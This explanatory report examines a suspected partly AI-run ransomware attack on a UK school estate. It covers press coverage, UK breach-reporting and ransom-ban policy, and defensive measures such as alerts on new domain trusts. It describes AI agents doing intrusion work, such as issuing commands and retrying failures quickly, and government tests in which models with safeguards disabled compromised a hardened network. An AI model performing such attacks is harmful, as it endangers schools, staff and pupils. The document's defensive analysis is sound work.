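By December 2026 there was little doubt that an AI model could do the work Baciu attributes to AI. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network. They succeeded without help in every completed run, although the network was hardened and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, far less than brokers charge for a promising way into a real network.

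The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal would have to get round the safeguards or find a capable model without them, and might face active defenders. But few school networks are as well protected as the test network was. The NCSC reacted to the progress of the leading models that month with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which it said the risk had changed for all organisations.

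There is much less evidence of what criminals do with models, and most of it comes from individual cases such as JadePuffer, the Claude Code extortion and, with less certainty, the school attack. Martin reports that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws with AI's help, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Criminals may be slow to adopt new tools while the old ones still make money. They may also be using models without leaving a recognisable trace, since a command written by a model can be identical to one typed by a person.

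THE Journal's *Global Ransomware Attacks Rise 23% in Q3* (2026) reports NCC Group's finding that ransomware activity rose by 23% in the third quarter of 2026, when the school attack took place. North America and Europe accounted for the largest shares. The increase does not show that AI was responsible, because more affiliates or a better supply of stolen passwords could also have caused it.

The NCSC's own totals have the same limitation. Constantin reports that the NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026, of which 337 needed its support, and that it rated 80 as nationally significant. These totals cover every kind of cyber attack and end ten days before the first recorded activity on the school estate.

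In October, Woollacott (2026) reported in *The biggest change in ransomware* on data from Cohesity, which sells backup and data security products. Europe had become a primary target as attacks in the United States declined, and two groups accounted for a third of ransomware attacks in the UK. The headline includes the view that AI is making attacks "easier to scale and harder to predict", but a count of attacks by group cannot show that AI has this effect.

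The concentration does matter for the 2027 forecast. 3AM is a small operation, so all its affiliates could adopt AI models without much effect on UK totals. The totals would change noticeably only if affiliates of the largest groups did the same. That could happen quickly, because affiliates move between operations and take their methods with them.

### How the press told it

At least five news sites covered the investigation within about a day, and they differed in how sure they sounded about the model.

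| Account | Description of AI's part | Description of the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Baciu, 3 November | "Part Human, Part Agentic Loop" | "European Schools" in the title, a UK school estate in the text |
| Ahmed, 3 November | "Suspected"; "possible AI-assisted troubleshooting" | A UK school estate |
| Woollacott, 4 November | "AI-automated attacks" | "Schools" |
| Coker, 4 November | A "unique hybrid human-AI operation" | A UK school estate |
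| Ladner, 4 November | Agents worked at a speed no person could match | A British school |
| Ofonagoro, 4 November | "AI-assisted" in the headline, "possible AI use" in the summary | A UK school |

The strength of the claim varied from site to site rather than growing with each retelling. Ahmed's article, published on the afternoon of 3 November, was among the most careful. ITPro used the boldest wording the next morning, but Ofonagoro's summary that evening was cautious again. Headlines account for some of the difference. Under the "AI-automated attacks" headline, Woollacott explains that a person appeared to choose the objectives while an agent carried out repetitive steps, which is much closer to Baciu's account.

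That line also described the attack as "a campaign by the 3AM ransomware group", whereas Baciu's text attributes it to a single affiliate. Readers could easily conclude that 3AM had adopted AI and was using it against several schools.

Ladner makes the strongest claim about the timing, writing that a human programmer would have needed much longer to rewrite the command. The timings do not support this, because a person could have pasted the command in. He also writes that the attack proves AI agents are becoming members of organised ransomware crime, but a single case is weak evidence of such a trend.

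Coker's article is more careful but makes one similar change. Coker writes that the researchers noted that the speed of the rewrite indicates an AI agent wrote the commands. Baciu said only that a person writing the command by hand would be expected to take noticeably longer.

"AI-assisted" is also an awkward label, because it is the name of one of Bitdefender's three classes and the company did not put the school attack in that class. Ofonagoro's headline probably uses the term more loosely. But if a person was copying text to and from a chatbot, "AI-assisted" may be more accurate than "AI-automated".

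Some reports also dropped qualifications from Bitdefender's claim that this was the first case of its kind the company had documented in Europe. Woollacott quotes the phrase "first case of this kind" without either limit. Ladner keeps Europe and attributes the judgement to Bitdefender, but omits that it covers only cases the company had documented.

### Who benefits from the warning

Bitdefender has a commercial interest in the warning. Its advice to defenders includes putting an endpoint agent on every machine and blocking command shells where nobody uses them, and it sells products that do both. The investigation's web page also invites readers to contact the company about its business products. ITPro may also have had a small commercial interest, because its link to the investigation appears to be an affiliate link, which can earn the site a commission when readers buy something.

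These interests do not make the findings wrong. Baciu published the gaps between commands, which lets other people question his interpretation. He also acknowledged that a person might have been copying and pasting, which a company concerned only with sales could have left out.

Public bodies also have reasons to sound urgent. The NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, calls for urgent investment in resilience. Its headline describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", but omits the underlying assessment's qualifier, "highly likely".

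Coker quotes nobody outside Bitdefender, but much of the comment from other organisations on JadePuffer fits the less dramatic part of the warning, Baciu's argument that attackers can benefit from AI without inventing anything. Mishcon de Reya stressed that JadePuffer combined well-known methods, and Expel said it was not panicking yet. Neither response helps to establish whether a model took part in the school attack.

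## Consequences for the school and for UK policy

Little is publicly known about what happened to the school estate after 19 September. Bitdefender did not name it, and news reports from early November focus on how the attacker worked. The government has since announced that it will ban schools from paying ransoms, but it was working on that plan well before the attack.

### The aftermath

Coker, who gives the fullest timeline, does not say whether the schools cancelled any lessons. The attacker encrypted the machines on a Saturday, so staff may have had the rest of the weekend to respond before pupils returned. The effect on lessons would also depend on which 37 machines were encrypted. A school can teach without a room of laptops, but losing its domain controllers could stop staff and pupils from logging on.

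The only theft Coker reports is of 40 finance-related files. These may still contain personal data. A payroll file contains names and bank details, and a school's accounts may show which families receive free meals or owe money for a trip. The attacker also had administrator access across three domains, so they could have read much more than they copied.

The attacker very probably demanded a ransom, because 3AM's encryptor leaves a note in every folder it encrypts. Coker does not give an amount, say whether the estate paid, or report that anyone published the files. The 3AM leak site might not show for some time whether the estate paid or the files were published, because victims who pay do not appear there and, by late November, posts were appearing an average of 86 days after attacks. At that average, a post about an attack that ended on 19 September would appear in mid-December.

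Coker quotes nobody from the estate, the police or the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). A school can report a breach without announcing it publicly, so the absence of quotes does not suggest that the estate failed to report the attack to the police or the ICO.

### Reporting the breach

Under the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, a personal data breach includes losing access to personal data as well as having it stolen. Encrypting a school's attendance records can therefore be a breach even if nobody copies them.

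The organisation responsible for the data, known as the controller, must report a breach to the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell them without undue delay. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not to report.

Suppose the technician at Ash finds encrypted files at 8 a.m. on a Saturday. The group has 72 hours to report the breach, including the weekend, so the deadline is 8 a.m. on Tuesday. The 72 hours start when the group learns of the breach, even if the affiliate copied the payroll files five days earlier. By Tuesday the technician may know which machines the affiliate encrypted but not which files left the network. The group can report what it knows and send the rest later.

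Who must report the breach to the ICO depends on how the schools are organised. If a single academy trust (a charity that runs state-funded schools in England) is responsible for Ash, Beech and Cedar, the trust is normally the controller and makes one report. If they are council-maintained schools that share an IT team, each is normally responsible for its own data and may have to report separately. An outside company that handles the data for them must tell them about a breach without undue delay, but the schools must still report it to the ICO.

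The real school estate very probably had to report the breach to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), because stolen financial records can expose people to fraud and the attacker controlled directories of staff and pupil accounts. Whether it also had to write to staff or parents depends largely on what the 40 files contained. The fine for failing to report can reach £8.7 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher, although the ICO has usually reprimanded public bodies instead of fining them.

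The Department for Education asks schools in England to report serious cyber attacks to it and to Report Fraud, the national police reporting service. The department also supports the National Crime Agency's advice against paying ransoms. Early-2020s editions of its academy trust handbook required trusts to get permission before paying a ransom. These expectations apply only if the estate is in England, but Bitdefender does not specify where in the UK it is.

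### What other attacks cost

Two school attacks in 2025 had very different outcomes. They are included for comparison and are not evidence of what happened to this estate.

Blacon High School in Chester closed for at least two days after a ransomware attack in January 2025 while it had staff computers cleaned and rebuilt. OffSeq's *Ransomware attacks on schools and colleges*, a summary of a post by the security company Kaspersky, cites the school as an example of disruption lasting several days.

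In May 2025 ransomware hit the network that West Lothian Council in Scotland runs for its schools. The council kept the schools open and exams went ahead, but it later confirmed that the attackers had stolen some personal and sensitive data. The attack on Blacon looks worse in terms of lost school days, but pupils and parents in West Lothian may have to worry about the stolen data long after the network works again.

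Reliable figures for what a ransomware attack costs an individual school are scarce. Sophos (2026) puts the average cost of recovering from an attack in education at $2.26 million in 2026. The full survey behind that figure covered 226 IT and security leaders at institutions that ransomware had hit in the past year, 131 at schools or other providers for under-18s and 95 at universities and colleges.

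That average is a poor estimate of what a small group of UK schools would pay, because a few very large bills can raise an average a lot. If nine institutions spent $250,000 each and one spent $20.35 million, the average would also be $2.26 million, about nine times what most of them spent.

Ransom figures are even less certain. Comparitech's *2025 ransomware roundup* counts 251 attacks on education providers worldwide in 2025 and gives an average demand of $464,000, but that average covers only the 24 cases in which the demand was known. None of the institutions that reported an attack confirmed paying, and 12 said they had not met the attackers' demands. Most did not say whether they had paid, and any that had paid had good reason not to disclose it.

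### The planned ban on ransom payments

On 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the ban would cover schools. The government plans to pass the ban through its National Security Bill and to publish more detail in a National Cyber Action Plan later in December. The ban was not in force on 4 December, according to CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure*.

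The ban will also cover attacks in which criminals only steal data, and organisations that break it will face penalties including fines, according to *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026), which cites the BBC. Kaspersky's *Why ransomware attacks on educational institutions are sharply rising* argues that criminals became interested in schools when they began to demand money for not publishing data, so it matters for schools that the ban covers theft. If the ban had applied in September, a state-funded estate could not have paid to unlock its machines or to keep its finance files private.

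The ban will probably not apply to private schools, because they are not part of the public sector. It will probably not apply to a company that runs a school's network either, unless the company counts as critical national infrastructure. According to CircleID, the government has not yet established which internet, cloud and data centre companies will count. If an attacker encrypted a supplier's own servers holding several schools' data, the supplier might still be able to pay the ransom legally.

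The government also plans a duty to report ransomware, separate from the existing duty to report data breaches to the ICO. Medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days. Organisations outside the ban would have to tell the government within 24 hours of paying a ransom.

It is not clear how the reporting duty would apply to schools. The Cabinet Office refers to medium and large "businesses", while CircleID reports that the minister's statement to Parliament refers to organisations and uses the size definitions in the Companies Act. An academy trust is legally a company, and many trusts are big enough to count as medium or large, but a council-maintained school is not a company. The legislation will have to specify whether either must report.

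This scheme is weaker than officials first wanted. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, writes that they had hoped to make every victim report and to require a licence before any payment. Last year the government was still committed to making victims outside the ban declare any intention to pay, so that officials could block payments that broke sanctions law. The December announcement does not mention this requirement, and officials would now learn about a payment only after it was made.

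### The case for a ban

The government argues that criminals will stop attacking organisations that cannot pay. Suppose an affiliate has already bought access to a school's network and expects to spend £4,000 worth of time on the rest of the attack. If one school in ten pays £100,000, the attack brings in an average of £10,000, so it is worth continuing. If a ban cuts the proportion of schools that pay to one in fifty, the average falls to £2,000 and the affiliate would do better to look for another victim.

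A ban on ransom payments could also help a head teacher under pressure. An attacker who threatens to publish pupils' records is trying to frighten one person into paying, and that person could reply that the law forbids it. The decision would no longer depend on how well each school copes with threats.

The Cabinet Office says a strong majority of respondents to a public consultation supported government action. That shows political support but is not evidence that a payment ban works. The announcement also says that cyber attacks affected 43% of UK companies in 2025. Few of those attacks involved ransomware, so the figure is a poor estimate of how many organisations a ban might protect.

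### The case against a ban

In early 2025 RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, held a workshop with 38 participants, including insurers, incident responders and officials. Zorz reports that some of them thought a ban was unlikely to reduce attacks much, because most attackers are opportunistic and do not set out to attack the UK.

That objection is more persuasive about how attackers get in than about what they do next. The affiliate in the school attack spent at least nine days on the network and copied finance files, so they had time to realise that the victim was a school. An affiliate who enters a network by chance can still decide whether it is worth several days' work.

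Martin also points out that the government will tell organisations privately if they count as critical national infrastructure but will not publish a full list. A spokesperson did not respond when asked how the ban could deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. This weakness is serious for infrastructure but smaller for schools, because anyone can look up whether a school is state-funded.

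The workshop participants also thought a ban would do little damage to ransomware gangs, since the UK probably has "only a single-digit percentage of global ransomware victims". If the UK had 5% of victims and the ban covered a fifth of those, it would affect 1% of the market, a loss that gangs would easily survive. The ban could still help UK schools if it made them less profitable than other victims. Some of those other victims may be British companies, and Zorz notes that the ban could push attackers towards the private sector.

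If few schools pay now, a ban would also change an affiliate's expected income only slightly. It would do little harm to schools, except for the occasional one that has lost its backups and sees paying as the only way to recover its files. Even that school could not be sure that paying would work, because the attacker may not have saved the key, as happened in the first JadePuffer attack.

The critics' strongest argument is about support for victims. A school barred from paying needs help to rebuild, and Zorz writes that the ban's effectiveness will partly depend on such help. The Cabinet Office announced £90 million for small and medium-sized businesses alongside the ban, but no equivalent fund for schools. Without one, a desperate school might also pay secretly, which would leave the police knowing less than they did before the ban.

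AI could also weaken the deterrent. In the earlier example, the affiliate gave up because £4,000 of work would bring in only £2,000 on average. If a language model cut the cost of that work to £1,000, the attack would be profitable again despite the ban. Cheaper attacks can be profitable even when fewer victims pay. There is no good evidence yet that models have cut costs by nearly that much.

A ban may steer some affiliates away from state schools, but it is unlikely to reduce ransomware much overall. Any shift away from schools will be hard to measure because ransom payments had already been falling, according to Zorz, and attacks on schools are rare enough for the numbers to vary a lot by chance.

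### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a separate measure that would update the security rules for essential services. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) dates its introduction in the House of Commons to 12 November 2025, ten months before the school attack. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords the next day. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as "progressing through Parliament".

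The existing rules do not cover schools. According to Westminster Brief, they apply to energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services. The Bill would extend them to data centres, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) and critical suppliers, as MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) reports. It would not make schools themselves a regulated sector.

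Schools could still benefit through their suppliers, since many schools pay an outside company to manage their security. If the Bill covered the company that ran the network for Ash, Beech and Cedar, it would give that company new security duties. Business Quarter reports that technology providers could also have to tell customers about significant incidents, so the schools might learn sooner that an intruder had breached the supplier and have time to change shared passwords. A school group that employed its own technicians would benefit much less.

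It is hard to say whether the Bill would have made any difference to the school attack. Bitdefender does not know how the attacker got in, and the public accounts do not show whether an outside company managed the estate's network. The new duties might have helped if the attacker came in through such a company, but probably not if the attacker guessed a staff password.

The table sets out which rules would apply to whom in early December 2026.

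| Measure | Schools | IT suppliers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report data breaches to the ICO | Yes, as controllers | Must tell the school if they handle its data | In force |
| Ransom payment ban | State schools | Only if critical national infrastructure | Announced |
| Duty to report ransomware | Unclear | If medium or large | Announced |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No | Some, including managed service providers | Before Parliament in late November |

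### The official response

None of these measures is a response to the school attack. The government was discussing compulsory ransomware reporting more than two years before the December announcement, and it published its response to the consultation on payments in July 2025. The Cabinet Office's announcement mentions past attacks on the British Library and Royal Mail and a recent incident at the Department for Work and Pensions, but not the school attack or Bitdefender's finding.

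On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the closest it came to the subject of AI-run attacks. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with further legislation and consultation to follow. The government tabled it a month after the attacker encrypted the estate's machines but two weeks before Bitdefender published its investigation.

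## What the attack shows about defending a school network

Coker lists five measures that Bitdefender recommended after the attack: keeping administrator accounts separate between domains, treating backup systems as a target, restricting remote execution, blocking command shells on machines that never use them, and putting an endpoint agent on every machine. All five apply whether or not a language model took part. Each corresponds to something the attacker did between 10 and 19 September, but some would have helped much more than others.

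### Separate accounts and protected backups

The attacker stole passwords from the backup system on the first recorded day and linked three domains on the last. Storing each domain's administrator passwords separately could have made linking them harder. If Ash, Beech and Cedar each had their own backup server, a theft at Ash would expose only Ash's passwords, and the attacker would also have to steal a password at Beech to link the two.

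The technician would also need to be careful where she used her three accounts. Ransomware crews usually look for domain administrator accounts (Microsoft, 2025), and the school attacker used Mimikatz to extract logon secrets. If she logs on to one computer as administrator of all three schools, an attacker who controls it can learn as much from it as from the shared backup server.

Bitdefender's advice on backups includes reviewing them for "malicious intent", which means planning for someone trying to destroy the copies as well as for fires and failed disks. A disconnected copy of the system state would have survived the attacker's deletions, as would an "immutable" copy, which nobody can change once it exists. Neither would have protected the passwords on the backup server, because the attacker only had to read them.

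The age of the backups also matters. The attacker created two domain administrator accounts on Monday 14 September and encrypted the machines on Saturday. If the estate had kept only the last five nightly backups, every copy of the directory would probably have contained those accounts. In Education Business' *Taking steps to prevent cyber incidents*, the NCSC advises schools to keep a backup off the network because malware has often been present for some time before an attack. Even with a clean copy, recovery can be slow. The US Department of Defense warned in September 2024 guidance that removing a determined intruder from Active Directory may mean resetting every user's password or rebuilding the directory.

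### Remote commands, shells and unmanaged machines

On 12 and 13 September the attacker used stolen credentials to send commands to another machine through WMI. Few school computers need to do this. If the machines at Ash accepted remote commands only from the technician's computer, an affiliate with her password could not control them from a classroom PC. Bitdefender also advises restricting administrative shares, which are hidden network folders that let an administrator open another computer's disk. These restrictions could have hampered the attacker at several stages, but the technician would first have to check which of her tools, including the backup software, use the same connections.

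Blocking shells is harder and would probably have helped less. PowerShell was active on 73% of the machines in Bitdefender's 2025 study, and someone would have to check what it was doing on those machines before blocking it. The backup server and the domain controllers, which mattered most in this attack, are also where a technician is most likely to need a shell. A block makes more sense on a school's reception computer, and it should cover wmic as well as PowerShell because the attacker used both. An attempt to open a shell there would also be a useful warning.

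The case for putting a security agent on every machine is stronger, because both the school attacker and the 3AM attacker of early 2025 worked from a machine without one. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a large educational institution with 33 servers and 11 domain controllers. The intruder worked from an unmanaged device and already controlled a domain administrator account.

If the attacker's machine was a forgotten school computer, a security agent on it might have blocked the attacker or recorded which programs they ran, and perhaps shown whether one of those programs was passing commands to and from a model. If the attacker had brought the machine to the network, the estate could not have installed an agent on it and would have needed a way to stop unknown devices from connecting.

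### An alert on a new domain trust

Baciu suggests one more measure outside the five recommendations. A new trust between domains is "a rare change and cheap to alert on".

Watching for new domain trusts takes little work because Windows can already record them. According to Microsoft's *4706(S): A new trust was created to a domain*, Windows generates event 4706 for each new trust, and only on domain controllers, so a school needs to collect these records from just a few servers. Patzke's (2019) public detection rule, *A New Trust Was Created To A Domain*, does little more than search for that event number. It lists one cause of false alarms, a legitimate extension of the domain structure, such as when a fourth school joins the group.

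*Detection of Trust Relationship Modifications in Domain or Tenant Policies* (2025), from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, also covers changes to existing trusts and the commands used to make them. Monitoring for these too would catch more, but a small team would have more to set up and check.

An alert on every remote command would be far less practical than an alert on every new trust. Suppose the technician and her management software send 200 remote commands a day across the three schools, and nobody has created a trust for two years. Suppose an affiliate then spends nine days on the network, sends 40 remote commands and creates two trusts, and the technician needs two minutes to check each alert.

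| Over the nine days | Alert on every remote command | Alert on every new trust |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,800 | 0 |
| Alerts caused by the affiliate | 40 | 2 |
| Chance that a given alert is real | 1 in 46 | Certain |
| Time needed to check them all | About 61 hours | 4 minutes |

The technician would soon stop reading the first kind of alert. She could check the second by asking whether any colleague had set up a trust that day.

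In the real attack, though, an alert on the first trust might have given the estate only a few hours' warning, and only if someone saw it at the weekend, because the attacker joined the domains and encrypted the machines on the same Saturday. An alert on new domain administrators would have been more useful, because the attacker created two of them five days before the encryption. Schools rarely appoint domain administrators, so false alarms should still be few. A school group should have both alerts, but if it can manage only one, it should choose the one for new administrators.

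### What a model changes

The retries of 13 September suggest how a school could detect the noise that Ladner describes. If the estate had recorded the failures, an alert on five failed remote commands from the same machine within ten minutes would have caught the retries, because consecutive attempts were at most 101 seconds apart. The alert would have worked whether a person or a model was responsible.

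Such an alert would cause more false alarms than one on new trusts, because a badly written maintenance script can also fail five times in a row. The technician would have to adjust the threshold for her network. The alert may also become less useful as models improve and need fewer attempts.

Finding the intruder was harder for the school estate than responding in time. The school attacker was in the network for at least nine days, so a good alert on 10 or 14 September would have given staff far more time than they needed to act. Speed can still help an attacker. The JadePuffer agent recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds, and no school technician could investigate one that quickly.

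The final Saturday is different because joining the domains took about three hours, and a model that cut this to 20 minutes would remove most of the warning a trust alert could give. Defenders would then have more reason to let software respond without waiting for a person, for example by disconnecting a machine or disabling an account. Microsoft says its automatic protection stopped the attack on the educational institution before the intruder could deploy the ransomware.

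An automatic response to a false alarm could lock the technician out of the network on the first morning of term. Automatic responses are safer when rare events trigger them. Disabling an account that has just created an unexpected trust would seldom disrupt a school, but disabling every account that sends a remote command would do so daily.

### The official standards for schools

The Department for Education's *Cyber security* standard, which applies to schools and colleges in England, already covers part of Bitdefender's advice.

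| Bitdefender's advice | What the department's standard requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate administrator accounts for each domain | Administrator accounts that staff do not use for everyday work | Any mention of separate domains |
| Backups that can withstand a deliberate attack | Three immutable copies on at least two devices, one of them off-site | Protection for passwords stored on the backup server |
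| Restricted remote execution | Remote access switched off when not required | Specific limits on commands between machines inside the network |
| Shells blocked where nobody uses them | Removal of unnecessary software | Any mention of built-in shells |
| An endpoint agent on every machine | Centrally managed and monitored anti-malware software on all devices | A requirement to record activity in enough detail for an investigation |
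| An alert on new domain trusts | A discussion with IT support about how much to log | Any mention of trusts |

The standard is strongest on backups and weakest on movement between machines, which was central to this attack. It directs IT support to configure the network so that malware cannot easily spread to critical systems, but doesn't specify how. A school could follow every specific instruction in it and still store the administrator passwords for three domains on one server.

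One of its rules would make an alert on new administrators especially effective. A senior leader or trustee must approve any change to an account's privileges before IT support makes it. An unapproved new domain administrator is a sign of either a breach of the rules or an intruder, and either is worth investigating.

The department's deadlines are confusing. Schools should be working towards the whole standard by 2030, but they should already be meeting the parts on user accounts and anti-malware, and must back up their data now. Schools in the department's risk protection arrangement, an alternative to commercial insurance, have a more immediate reason to comply, because their cover depends on having a response plan, giving staff the NCSC's free training and keeping three copies of their data.

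Under the NCSC's backup rules, as the Department for Education relays them, schools should disconnect at least one backup, use separate login details for cloud backups and let only authorised devices change the copies. Following these rules would make it harder for an affiliate who had taken over the main network to destroy every backup. The NCSC also offers schools a free action plan, an exercise for practising their response and an early warning service for malicious activity.

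The Department for Education's *Ransomware playbook* provides technical guidance on responding to ransomware, for use alongside a school's own incident plan. The department last reviewed it on 17 July 2026, two months before the attack. Schools seem to need this help, because they still struggled to recover quickly from attacks even though the share of teachers in England who had received cyber security training rose from 61% to 72% in a year, according to Ofqual's *Schools show improved cyber training rates but recovery times slow*.

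### What a small IT team can afford

Money is a serious obstacle to some of this work. Connection Technologies' *Cyber Security for Schools UK 2026* suggests that a typical secondary school with 800 pupils should budget £15,000 to £30,000 a year, or about £19 to £38 per pupil. The company sells services, so it has a commercial interest in the estimate. The paper also describes Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, as an expected minimum, but the Department for Education requires it of colleges and not of schools.

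Several of the most useful measures mainly take time. The technician at Ash can stop using one password for three schools, move the other schools' passwords off the shared backup server and find out whether anyone still needs the old computer in Cedar's storeroom. If nobody does, she can disconnect it, which is less work than protecting it. She can also keep a backup on a disk that she unplugs, and have alerts about new trusts and administrators sent to her phone. These steps would be a better start than trying to block shells on hundreds of computers.

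Watching the network at night and at weekends is much harder for one person. The attacker sent the retried commands on a Sunday and encrypted the machines on a Saturday. A school group could share the duty among its technicians or pay an outside service to do it. A service that waited until Monday to email the technician would not have helped in this attack.

Bitdefender's *The ABCs of Cybersecurity in Education* recommends the company's own round-the-clock monitoring service to schools with limited budgets and staff. Schools can buy their endpoint agents from another company, such as Microsoft or Sophos. All three companies sell these agents, but they also all describe intruders working from unprotected machines, which is a good reason to take the advice seriously.

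Of all the advice, blocking shells is closest to a product Bitdefender sells, PHASR, which learns how each user works and restricts tools such as PowerShell and WMI to the actions that user needs. The company says PHASR restricted 95.1% of "attack surface abuse" in tests with early customers in 2024, which doesn't mean it stopped 95.1% of attacks. Data Centre Solutions' *Bitdefender 'redefines' endpoint security* describes PHASR as an add-on to the company's main security platform, so a school that already pays for the platform may have to pay extra. Windows has its own controls for blocking programs, which a school could try first on a few office computers.

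Bitdefender has less to gain from the rest of its advice, because schools can follow it without buying anything from the company. They can separate their administrator accounts, keep a backup disconnected and limit remote commands, and Windows already records new domain trusts.
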